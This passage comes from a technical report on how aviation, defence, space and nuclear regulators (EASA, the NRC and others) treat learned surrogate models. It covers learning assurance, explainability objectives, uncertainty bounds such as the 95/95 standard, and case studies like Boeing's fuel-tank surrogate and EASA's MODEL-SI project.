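Under Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, the aircraft system as a whole still has to meet written requirements in the usual way. For the learned part, developers provide learning assurance, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. This evidence should show that the model meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on and in all foreseeable conditions.

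A hypothetical military example shows how this works in practice. Three engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, imagine a neural network that finds an approaching aircraft in the camera images from a refuelling tanker. They turn one requirement about the weather into requirements for the data:

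| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Works in clear and cloudy skies |
| Learned component | Works on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Data | Each of these four conditions makes up 25% of the images in the training set and the main test sets |
| Labelling | The average brightness of an image determines which condition it belongs to |

A reviewer can follow this chain from the system to an individual image, but it ends at the data and does not include the weights. The reviewer can also find mistakes in it. For example, someone who knows nothing about the network can notice that average brightness seems a poor way to distinguish a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon.

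Surrogate builders have an advantage here because they choose which simulations to run. They can decide how many should cover take-off or a nearly empty fuel tank, then show that they ran that many. The tanker engineers, by contrast, expected to need artificial images because real ones would not cover all the conditions.

A learned model's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers may use it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace a prediction to a rule can at least check that the model made it within the declared conditions.

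After training and testing the model, developers have to install it on its final hardware and verify it again. Engineers usually draw the development process as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's version has one V for learning and another for implementation, so the agency calls it W-shaped.

Werner and colleagues point out that EASA tells developers what to achieve, but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving it. A research project called MLEAP tried to help. According to EASA, its three technical topics were how to show that data are complete and representative, that a model works on unseen data, and that the model is robust. Interpretability was not one of them. The researchers tried out their methods on speech recognition, maintenance inspection and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

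#### A limit on how critical the model may be

Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A for a catastrophe down to E for no effect on safety. Surrogates are trained on labelled examples, and EASA will at first accept such models only at level C or below. Its reasons are that authorities have little experience with them and that some methods of demonstrating safety at the highest levels don't exist yet.

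Engineers can sometimes assign a lower level to a component when an independent one backs it up. EASA will not initially allow this for items within a learned component. A simple fallback function, like the one for stopping distances described earlier, could still make an aircraft safer, but it would not reduce the level of evidence the learned component needs.

### The two surrogate objectives

EASA applies all its general learning assurance objectives to surrogates. It adds two more because a surrogate imitates another model.

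Under Objective SU-01, developers should record how accurate the reference model is, to support checks on the surrogate's accuracy. EASA notes that engineers sometimes use a surrogate only to search for a good design, then obtain the official results from the simulator. When the surrogate replaces the simulator completely, its accuracy should match the simulator's credibility, or engineers should compensate for the difference.

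In Objective SU-02, EASA asks developers to identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty that comes from using a surrogate. The agency calls replacing a physics-based model with a learned one "another step away from reality". It also warns that abrupt changes in the simulator's results can make it hard to build a suitable surrogate.

Suppose a surrogate predicts a load of 100 kilonewtons on a wing. The simulator's result is at most 2% higher than the surrogate's, and the real load is at most 5% higher than the simulator's. The real load could then be as high as

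$$100 \times 1.02 \times 1.05 = 107.1 \text{ kilonewtons}.$$

Engineers who compared the surrogate only with the simulator would add a margin of 2%, but they need about 7% because the simulator itself could be off by 5%. SU-01 addresses the simulator's error, and SU-02 addresses the error that the surrogate adds.

Neither objective requires a surrogate that engineers can read. A readable one could still help with both, for instance by revealing a physical effect missing from the simulator or a sudden jump in the surrogate.

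EASA also wants engineers to consider calibration. If a calibrated model gives many events a probability of 90%, about 90% of them happen. A surrogate that is usually accurate can still be badly calibrated if its error ranges are narrow where its predictions are poor.

#### Surrogates that never fly

Assurance levels are better suited to equipment on an aircraft than to a surrogate on an engineer's computer. EASA acknowledged in Issue 02 that some fields have no guidance for assessing the safety impact of such a model or for assuring its software. It planned to refer developers in those fields to existing standards for qualifying software tools, with stricter demands for more critical uses.

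According to EASA's 2026 paper, an AI tool may need no qualification if engineers fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. A surrogate that suggests wing shapes for engineers to simulate properly is therefore much easier to justify than one that fills in a loads database nobody will recalculate.

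### What EASA means by explainability

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a learned model produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two kinds, according to who needs the information:

| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, authorities and accident investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users |
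| Detail | A close account of how the model works | Only what suits the operation |
| Purposes | Relate outputs to inputs; find limits, errors and bias; support certification and investigations | Help users anticipate the system's behaviour, understand its decisions and trust it |

This distinction fits the apartment experiments, in which the formula helped the researchers more than the participants. EASA's aim of building trust is more doubtful, and the agency recognizes in its 2026 paper that operators may trust a system too much as well as too little.

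Developers have nine objectives for development and post-operational explainability:

| Objective | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | Identify who needs explanations, apart from the operators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs to have explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Enable the system to report its confidence in each output |
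| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the expected limits of performance |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays high enough |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 concern explanation in the sense used in earlier sections. The other six cover uncertainty, monitoring and record-keeping, and a team can meet them with an opaque network. EXP-05 is particularly useful for surrogates with many inputs, because EASA wants developers to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as the range of each one. Monitoring the distribution might catch unusual combinations of inputs that separate limits miss.

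For EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to serve at least three aims: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting any bias that remains in the model, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. Explanations could help substantially with the first two. The third is much harder to achieve because a ranking of inputs can't rule out a rare fault.

For EXP-03, EASA lists methods suited to image-processing networks, such as highlighting the pixels that influenced a decision. It describes the list as illustrative and expects better methods to emerge. An engineer with a surrogate would more naturally use Sobol indices or partial dependence plots, or a formula that needs no separate explanation. The word "reliable" in EASA's definition also matters when choosing a method, because some Shapley values assign importance to inputs that the surrogate ignores.

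#### Learning assurance comes first

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in a model and writes that without this confidence, "AI explainability is impractical". An explanation can't compensate for missing evidence about the data and the tests. Suppose a team trains a drag surrogate on simulator runs that used the wrong units for wing area. A perfectly faithful explanation would describe how the surrogate reproduces those wrong results.

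The order isn't strict, because explanations can reveal mistakes in the data, as in Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid. EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, which it admits may not make complex models such as neural networks transparent enough. If a model is still too opaque, EASA's framework has developers address the remaining risk in other ways.

Developers may also have to revisit their explanations after a change. EASA applies EXP-03 again if a company uses a model in a new place, gives it a new function or updates the software used to develop it. It normally doesn't do so if the company only moves the same model to different hardware.

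### EASA's own surrogate project

EASA commissioned Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) to study learned models in the certification of new aircraft, in a project called MODEL-SI. Such work builds on the existing practice of using simulation as evidence. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, for example, covers using simulation to show that a vertical take-off aircraft handles acceptably.

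The MODEL-SI researchers combined a fast, crude simulator with slower and more accurate ones. They trained a network on many cheap results, then retrained part of it on a smaller number of better ones. They also built a version of a Gaussian process that combines several simulators, known as co-kriging. EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), the slides from the project's final event, gives these figures:

| | Bayesian neural network | Co-kriging |
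|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.06% | 3.9% |
| Average reported confidence | 97.3% | 88.2% |
| Training time | about 55 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Adjustable parameters | 174,932 | not given |

The network was more accurate by less than one percentage point. Its higher confidence isn't necessarily an advantage, because a model can be confident and wrong. The researchers calculated error and confidence with their own formulas, so the numbers are hard to compare with those from other studies.

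Their experience also shows why SU-01 matters. They had planned to use detailed flow simulations as the reference, but their simplified rotors did not capture the flow and wakes properly. Simulations with rotating rotors worked better but required too much computation to build a database within a 20-month project. A surrogate fitted to the simplified simulations would have reproduced their errors.

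In the slides, the researchers reported that black-box models were difficult to explain and that errors were difficult to investigate. They concluded that reliability had to improve before these methods could be used in certification, and they suggested using several methods as a precaution. These are the researchers' views, not official EASA positions.

One of their results gave some physical insight without a readable model. When they grouped simulated flights by the loads on a drone's structure, they found that loads might rise at one mass. They suspected a resonance, in which a structure vibrates strongly at certain frequencies. Engineers could check this with a separate calculation or test.

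### Boeing's fuel-tank surrogate

Fuel vapour in an aircraft's tank can explode if it is at the right temperature and there is enough oxygen. To reduce this risk, many airliners pump nitrogen-enriched air into their tanks. To certify such a system under US rules, manufacturers simulate more than 10,000 flights with varied conditions and calculate how much of the time the tanks are flammable.

In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues from Boeing and Ghent University built a surrogate for this simulator. They used 75% of 12,000 simulated flights for training and the rest for testing. An earlier network of theirs had predicted 109 quantities more than 10,000 times faster than the simulator. The new models predict only the 19 that the flammability calculation needs: ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for each minute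 of flight.

The researchers didn't train the networks to answer "flammable" or "safe" directly. They apply a short rule to the predictions instead. A minute counts as flammable if

$$T_{\min} < \hat{T}_i < T_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{O}_j > O_{\lim}$$

for at least one temperature $\hat{T}_i$ and at least one oxygen level $\hat{O}_j$. The networks are opaque, but an engineer can read the rule and see which temperature and oxygen level triggered it. Widening the temperature range or lowering the oxygen limit makes the surrogate more cautious.

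As the researchers state the rule, the temperature and the oxygen level don't have to come from the same part of the fuel system. The rule could therefore count some safe minutes as flammable, which would be an error on the safe side.

The best version was a deep ensemble. The researchers trained several networks from different random starting weights, averaged their predictions, and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. They tried ensembles of 3 to 51 networks. The error was lowest with 51, while the quality of the error ranges levelled off at about 23.

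#### Why 99.973% is less impressive than it looks

Precision is the share of the minutes the surrogate classified as flammable that were flammable in the simulator. Recall is the share of the simulator's flammable minutes that the surrogate identified.

| | Earlier network | New network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Recall | 0.937 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy | 99.918% | 99.961% | 99.973% |

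These scores are enough to work out how rare flammable minutes are. Let $\pi$ be the share of all minutes that are flammable, $P$ the precision, $R$ the recall and $A$ the accuracy. The surrogate misses a share $(1-R)\pi$ of all minutes. It correctly flags a share $R\pi$, and because correct flags make up a fraction $P$ of all flags, the false alarms must be $R\pi(1-P)/P$. Misses and false alarms together make up all the errors:

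$$1 - A = \pi\left[(1-R) + \frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right].$$

With the unrounded scores for the ensemble,

$$\pi = \frac{0.00027}{0.0144 + 0.0250} \approx 0.0069.$$

About 0.7% of the minutes are flammable, and the other two models' scores give almost the same figure. A model that labelled every minute safe would be about 99.3% accurate but miss all the flammable ones.

In 100,000 minutes, about 686 would be flammable. The ensemble would detect 676 of them, miss 10 and raise 17 false alarms. It is a good classifier, with about 4% as many errors as the model that always predicts "safe". Precision and recall show this much better than accuracy does. Heidari and colleagues also considered accuracy insufficient and compared the models by F1, which combines precision and recall.

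The ECSS handbook suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model with an F1 above 0.9 performs very well, though it stresses that the acceptable level depends on the application. All three fuel-tank models score above 0.9, including the earlier network, which missed 6.3% of flammable minutes, so the rule of thumb is clearly not a safety limit.

For certification, the most important figure is the total time for which tanks across the fleet are flammable. The ratio of the predicted total to the simulator's total is $R/P$, because false alarms add to the total and misses reduce it:

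| | Earlier network | New network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted flammable time ÷ simulator's flammable time | 0.997 | 1.027 | 1.011 |

The earlier network is the worst at classifying individual minutes but has the most accurate total, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Its total is 0.3% too low, which is the dangerous direction, while the ensemble's is about 1% too high. This isn't a good reason to prefer the earlier network, since its errors might not cancel for a different aircraft or set of flights. The comparison suggests that a team seeking approval should test the total as well as the individual minutes.

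#### How the work measures up to EASA's objectives

Heidari and colleagues cite EASA's guidance and call their work an initial step, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished certification case. The larger gap concerns SU-01, because all their scores compare the surrogate with the simulator, and they don't report how well the simulator's temperatures and oxygen levels match measurements from real tanks. Boeing may have that evidence elsewhere, but a certification case would need to include it.

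They made more progress on SU-02, comparing three ways of estimating uncertainty. They found the ensemble's estimates the most reliable, though "occasionally overconfident". The predictions of networks trained on the same flights can agree and still be wrong. A second method, which trains networks to predict the upper and lower limits directly, gave wider ranges. The third, which randomly switches off parts of one network, gave inconsistent results.

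The ensemble could also detect unfamiliar flights. Maintenance flights have unusual oxygen levels at the start, and when the researchers left them out of the training data, the networks' predictions for them differed more from one another. A monitor like the one in EXP-05 or EXP-07 could use these differences to alert engineers when to run the simulator instead.

However, the researchers don't carry the uncertainty through to the final result. They describe how to make the flammability rule more cautious, but don't report scores for a more cautious version or an error range for the total flammable time. They leave calibration to future work.

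They also leave explainability to future work, apart from the readable rule at the end. This matters because, if the ensemble misses 1.4% of flammable minutes overall, it could miss far more on one kind of flight, such as short flights in hot weather. Engineers could look for such a weakness by scoring each kind of flight separately, without explaining the networks. An explanation might then help them find its cause, such as an input that the networks hardly use.

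### Which of these rules are in force?

Issue 02 is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA is also basing its rulemaking on it, according to the terms of reference in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so it is the best guide to what European rules may require.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

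Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that, according to EASA, the proposal would classify AI systems by how much authority they have, with safety impact as an additional criterion. Authority is an awkward measure for a surrogate that produces certification data, because the surrogate never controls an aircraft, but an error in it could affect every aircraft of that type. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA is working on AI tools separately, as part of a programme that runs until 2027.

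In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment. It extends the guidance to models that learn by trial and error, to AI based on logic and explicit knowledge, and to systems that operate under remote human supervision or with no person present. The blog post on its opening chapters also describes a new idea called net safety benefit. Developers who can show that an AI system makes flying safer overall could apply to lower its assurance level by one, except where failure would be most catastrophic. This would give a team with an accurate but opaque model another way to argue for its approval.

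The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and it favours introducing AI gradually. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and doesn't set requirements that a manufacturer could certify a surrogate against.

European and American industry groups are jointly writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. De Cacqueray and colleagues described it as forthcoming in 2025. It will cover data management, model design, testing and implementation, and developers will use it alongside existing standards such as DO-178C. At first it will apply only to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, which includes most surrogates in this report.

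### Defence and space

Civil rules don't automatically apply to military aircraft. EASA's legislation excludes them, and each European country regulates the airworthiness of its own. But military authorities often adapt civil standards, and the European Defence Agency has common criteria that draw on both civil and military ones.

Defence ministries have also adopted general principles on explanation. NATO's six principles for responsible AI include "Explainability and Traceability". The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), implements five principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and that designers deliberately provide for this.

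The US Department of Defense adopted a principle of traceability in 2020. Under this principle, relevant staff should understand the technology and how developers built it, and methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

None of these principles requires a formula that a person can read. A team could satisfy much of the American principle by documenting where its simulator runs came from and how it trained and tested the surrogate. This kind of traceability is close to EASA's learning assurance. The British principle covers outputs as well, but how much understanding is "appropriate" depends on the person and the task. The US military has evidence from its own research programme on explainable AI that explanations help only with some tasks.

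Civil learning assurance should transfer well to military surrogates that engineers use for design, because the same physics governs airflow around a fighter's wing and an airliner's, and engineers can simulate the conditions they expect. De Cacqueray and colleagues also found the civil process easy to illustrate with their refuelling network, which they assigned to level D because a failure would have only minor effects on safety.

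EASA's approach is likely to transfer less well when an opponent can influence the inputs. The refuelling example covers two types of aircraft, which approach the tanker in a predictable way. A system that recognizes targets may face camouflage, decoys or jamming designed to take it outside its operational design domain. De Cacqueray and colleagues think EASA's specifications may not be enough, and that military standards may need to add requirements for mission importance, robustness in combat and ethics.

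According to the ECSS handbook, space agencies have no finished standards for AI, and each project sets its own. The handbook excludes category A software, the most critical class. For other software it recommends a "safety cage", in which conventional software runs alongside the learned model and keeps the system away from dangerous states. Engineers can read and verify the conventional software even if they can't read the model.

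### Which surrogate designs does this allow?

EASA's initial limit excludes any learned component at levels A and B, whether or not people can read it. A fitted formula with three terms would be excluded just as a neural network is, if EASA treated it as a learned model. The first version of the industry standard does not cover surrogates that keep learning in service, so their developers would have to agree with the authority on other evidence.

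At level C and below, a team can use an opaque surrogate if they provide enough evidence about the data, the tests and the simulator. They must also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, monitor the inputs and record what happens. An ensemble like the fuel-tank surrogate meets these requirements fairly well once its developers calibrate it and add the missing evidence about the simulator. Teams have the most freedom with surrogates for early design.

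A readable model doesn't automatically have every property that helps meet EASA's objectives. A short formula makes EXP-02 and EXP-03 much easier to meet, but it gives no error range, so engineers would have to add one, for example by conformal prediction. A Gaussian process comes with an error estimate but needs separate explanations. In the MODEL-SI project, it was also nearly as accurate as the neural network and took far less time to train. A network that corrects an established physical formula is another good candidate, because engineers can justify the formula in the conventional way and limit how far the network may change the formula's result.

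EASA has noticed that its safety standards are pushing some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge. Surrogate builders could go further by using symbolic regression to find a formula, deriving it from physics, and then developing it as ordinary software with every term traced to a requirement. This would work for dynamic pressure, but not for most of the Michigan formulas, whose coefficients are justified only by the data.

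## What do nuclear regulators require?

Nuclear regulators have relied on accident calculations for decades, because nobody can break the largest pipe in a working power reactor to find out whether the fuel survives. They examine the whole calculation, including the experiments behind it and the allowance for error. A surrogate used in a safety analysis has to fit into this procedure. In aviation, EASA has written two objectives specifically for surrogates, but the main US rule on reactor cooling doesn't mention surrogates or machine learning.

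### How engineers justify a reactor code

Most power reactors use water to cool their fuel. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes, and emergency systems have to replace it before the fuel's metal casing overheats. Engineers calculate the outcome with what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an evaluation model. The model consists of one or more computer codes and everything else that affects the answer, such as input values, assumptions and the treatment of results.

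The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes how to develop and assess such a model. According to a notice announcing the guide, NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), guides in this series describe methods that the agency's staff accept. The main steps are:

| Step | What engineers do | Example for a broken pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose | Choose the accident, the plant and the quantities that safety depends on | Peak temperature of the fuel's casing |
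| Rank the phenomena | Ask experts which physical processes matter most | Heat transfer as water covers the fuel again |
| Gather experiments | Find or run tests of single processes and of whole systems, and check that small-scale results apply to a full-size plant | Electrically heated rods flooded from below |
| Build the model | Combine physical laws with fitted formulas | A formula for critical heat flux |
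| Assess the model | Compare it with the experiments and estimate its errors | Calculated and measured casing temperatures |

The experts' ranking determines where most of the effort goes. If they rank an important process too low, the experiments may not test it and the uncertainty analysis may leave it out. Engineers can check the ranking with an explanation method, using a fast surrogate to calculate Sobol indices for the code's uncertain inputs. If an input that the experts considered minor has a total index of 0.3, then the experts, the code or the surrogate must be wrong, or the engineers chose an unrealistic range for that input. Agreement between the indices and the ranking is weaker evidence, because a process missing from the code can't have an index.

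Under an NRC review plan, staff check that the evaluation model can simulate the accident adequately. They also check that engineers have either estimated the uncertainty or shown that the results are conservative.

A surrogate makes this assessment harder. Engineers can apply a general code to both a small test rig and a full-size reactor, so measurements from the rig help show whether the code is accurate. A surrogate fitted to one reactor usually can't predict the rig, because its inputs don't describe the rig's pipes and heaters. The rig measurements then support the surrogate only indirectly, through the code it imitates.

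### What the US cooling rule demands

The rule for loss-of-coolant accidents is 10 CFR 50.46. The text in force on 17 July 2026, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, has three numerical limits:

- The casing must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the casing's thickness at any point.
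- The reaction between the casing and the water must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the casing around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel's radioactivity requires. The temperature limit is close to the 1,477 kelvin threshold that Jeong and colleagues used for their reactor surrogate, although they applied it to the core exit.

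Engineers can meet the rule with a deliberately conservative calculation with prescribed features. Otherwise they have to describe the accident realistically, compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty from the method and the inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. A surrogate that supplied the temperatures would be part of the evaluation model, so its error would count as uncertainty in the method, but the rule does not require the model to be interpretable.

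Plant owners must also estimate the effect of every change to the model and every error they find in it. A change is significant if it moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), and the owner then has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for further action. Smaller changes are added up by absolute value, so corrections of +20, −20 and +20 °F count as 60 °F, which is significant, even though the net change is only 20 °F. This prevents errors from cancelling, as they did in the total flammable time from Boeing's earlier fuel-tank network. The rule would also make it inconvenient to retrain a surrogate often, since each new version could give a slightly different temperature.

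A petition described by the NRC proposed replacing these temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% in small pipe breaks and 10% in large ones. A surrogate for that rule would have to predict thousands of separate ruptures rather than one peak temperature.

### Why 59 runs are enough

A common interpretation of "high level of probability" is the 95/95 standard, under which engineers must be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible cases stay below the calculated bound. They can meet this standard with 59 simulator runs, no matter how many uncertain inputs the code has.

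Let $T_{95}$ be the temperature that 95% of possible cases stay below. Engineers don't know its value. They draw every uncertain input at random from its range, run the simulator, and repeat this with new random values. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a result below $T_{95}$. Because the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ results fall below it is $0.95^n$. In every other case, at least one result is above $T_{95}$, so the largest result is a valid upper bound. As with failure-free tests, the engineers therefore need

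$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95.$$

The left side is 0.949 with 58 runs and 0.952 with 59, so the largest of 59 results is above $T_{95}$ with at least 95% confidence.

The derivation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the engineers must choose realistic input ranges and sample at random. The 95% applies only once the accident has begun, so up to 5% of such accidents could exceed the bound, but the accident is very unlikely.

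The maximum of 59 results can be unnecessarily high if one run is extreme. With 93 runs, engineers can use the second-largest result and keep the same confidence. The chance that fewer than two of the 93 exceed $T_{95}$ is

$$0.95^{93} + 93 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{92} \approx 0.05.$$

The US rule has three numerical limits, but 59 runs can still be enough. If every run meets all three, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible cases do too. They need more runs, 124 by the usual formula, to state an upper bound for each of the three quantities and have all three hold at once.

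### What changes with thousands of surrogate runs

A surrogate can evaluate 10,000 cases quickly, which almost eliminates the uncertainty from taking a small sample. But the resulting bound applies to the surrogate's predictions, and the engineers need a bound on the simulator's results.

One cautious way to combine the two is to choose $a$ so that at most 2.5% of the surrogate's predictions exceed it, and $b$ so that at most 2.5% of its underestimates exceed it. The simulator's temperature can be above $a + b$ only if the surrogate predicted more than $a$ or underestimated the temperature by more than $b$, so at most 5% of the simulator's results can exceed $a + b$. If the engineers are 97.5% confident in each bound, they can be at least 95% confident in both.

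Finding $a$ takes only surrogate runs. To find $b$, the engineers need fresh simulator runs, and by the same reasoning as before they need

$$1 - 0.975^n \ge 0.975,$$

which gives $n = 146$. They therefore need more simulator runs to test the surrogate than the 59 they would have needed without it, and they also have to make the runs used to fit it.

Suppose, for illustration, that casing temperatures are normally distributed around 950 °C with a standard deviation of 60 °C, and that the surrogate's predictions have the same distribution.

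| Method | Typical upper bound | Margin below 1,204 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 59 simulator runs | 1,089 °C | 115 °C |
| 10,000 surrogate runs, ignoring its error | 1,051 °C | 153 °C |
| 10,000 surrogate runs, largest underestimate 10 °C | 1,081 °C | 123 °C |
| 10,000 surrogate runs, largest underestimate 40 °C | 1,111 °C | 93 °C |

The surrogate seems to add 38 °C of margin if the engineers ignore its error. With an error of 10 °C, the gain shrinks to 8 °C. With an error of 40 °C, they would have done better with 59 simulator runs and no surrogate.

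This method is conservative because it adds a large error to a high prediction, and the two may rarely occur together. Engineers can divide the 5% differently or justify assumptions about the errors. They can also reuse the surrogate to answer many other questions, such as which inputs matter or how the result changes with a different pump, but it may not save work if they need only a single temperature bound.

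Reading the surrogate adds nothing to the 95/95 calculation, but it can reveal faults that the calculation allows. Suppose a formula contains a sudden jump, like the one in the Michigan formula for fuel temperature, and the jump causes wrong predictions in 1% of cases. The chance that 146 random tests all miss it is $0.99^{146}$, or about 23%. The surrogate could then meet the 95/95 standard with the fault still in it, though a reviewer who read the formula might notice it immediately.

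### The NRC's plan to approve the process

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules in response to a presidential order. One part would change how engineers get permission to use a new calculation method. At present, a plant owner may need NRC approval to replace a method described in the plant's safety report, even if the new method is more accurate.

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a proposed section, 10 CFR 50.221, that would let owners set up a programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. If the NRC approved the programme for a particular method, the owner could change that method without further approval, provided the new version met the programme's criteria. The checks would have to be stricter where an error would be riskier. The programme would be voluntary, and the NRC rules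 out a single generic version because the physics and the uncertainties differ too much between reactors.

This could suit surrogates well. A team might agree in advance on the number of test runs, the largest acceptable error and the range of valid inputs, then refit the surrogate whenever new data arrive. The proposal defines credibility as trust in a model's ability to make accurate and appropriate predictions for its intended use. An opaque surrogate could meet that definition, though reviewers in a particular programme might still ask for explanations.

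The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, support the rule in general but disagree with the agency about who would benefit. The NRC thinks the change could be especially useful for new reactor designs, because their owners could update their methods as operating data accumulated. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee replies that developers of advanced reactors may find such a programme difficult because they lack operating experience. It expects the programme to appeal more to established vendors, who have decades of test data. This point seems stronger for surrogates, since a new reactor's simulator may itself be supported by few experiments. The committee also understands the new freedom to cover only low- and medium-risk models, which would leave the most important calculations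 under direct review.

The committee wants the guidance to state that "modeling and simulation" includes digital twins and risk assessments as well as traditional accident codes. That definition would make it easier to tell which surrogates the rule covers.

The proposal would also let owners use calculated risk to show that a plant change is too small to need approval. According to the committee, the change would have to raise the frequency of core damage by less than $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per reactor each year. That limit is 2.5% of the total for a plant with a total frequency of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A surrogate that misjudged accident sequences making up 3% of the total could hide an increase of that size or create a false one, so 97% accuracy would not be enough unless the surrogate made the same errors before and after the change.

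For events expected once every 10,000 to one million years, draft guidance would allow realistic calculations but require engineers to consider cliff-edge effects, in which a slightly worse condition leads to a much worse outcome. Smooth surrogates, such as polynomials and most Gaussian processes, tend to blur these edges, so engineers would need to run the simulator near any suspected edge. A partial dependence plot could help them decide where to look.

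None of this was final by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor rule completed under the order. It lets applicants use test data and analyses from government demonstration reactors, which could provide more evidence for checking simulators. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review the final version of the larger rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

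### What three regulators say about explainability

The fullest joint statement on AI from nuclear regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC. The agencies state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. They define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence.

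Regulators worry that reactor operators may be unable to tell when a black-box system is malfunctioning. With conventional equipment, operators can memorize the logic circuits, recognize when a circuit misbehaves, and compare one instrument with another. They can't do this with many AI systems. They might then distrust a good system, or stop checking a bad one and no longer be an effective backup. The regulators suggest training, displays of uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance. They don't claim that an explanation beside each prediction would solve the problem, which is consistent with the mixed results from air traffic controllers.

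They also write that it is not currently feasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. This is true of large neural networks but not of all AI systems. A formula found by symbolic regression is also learned from data, and anyone can see how its output depends on its inputs.

The regulators also claim that engineers cannot yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Testing can put an upper limit on a frozen surrogate's failure rate, but not one low enough for critical functions. The regulators conclude that safety may have to come from the surrounding system, such as conventional software that limits what the AI can do.

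The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has:

| | People can check the output before acting | Little time or opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three, such as tools that help design safety systems | Region four, such as control and protection algorithms |

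A surrogate that calculates accident temperatures for a licence fits best in region three. There is time to check its results, but an unnoticed error could affect safety, so the regulators call for a robust verification process. But in a risk study with thousands of surrogate results, being able to check each one in principle offers little protection.

The classification can also be misleading for systems that seem harmless. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which is not part of the reactor's safety equipment. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, each stop can trigger a reactor shutdown, and the safety systems have to work more often than they should. An explanation of the recommendation might list the turbine data that led to it without mentioning the reactor.

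The regulators recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, because engineers can analyse and understand more of its possible failures. They also favour dividing an AI system into smaller modules, which makes faults easier to trace and behaviour easier to explain. Interpretable models fit both recommendations better, but neither rules out opaque ones.

### What they have added since

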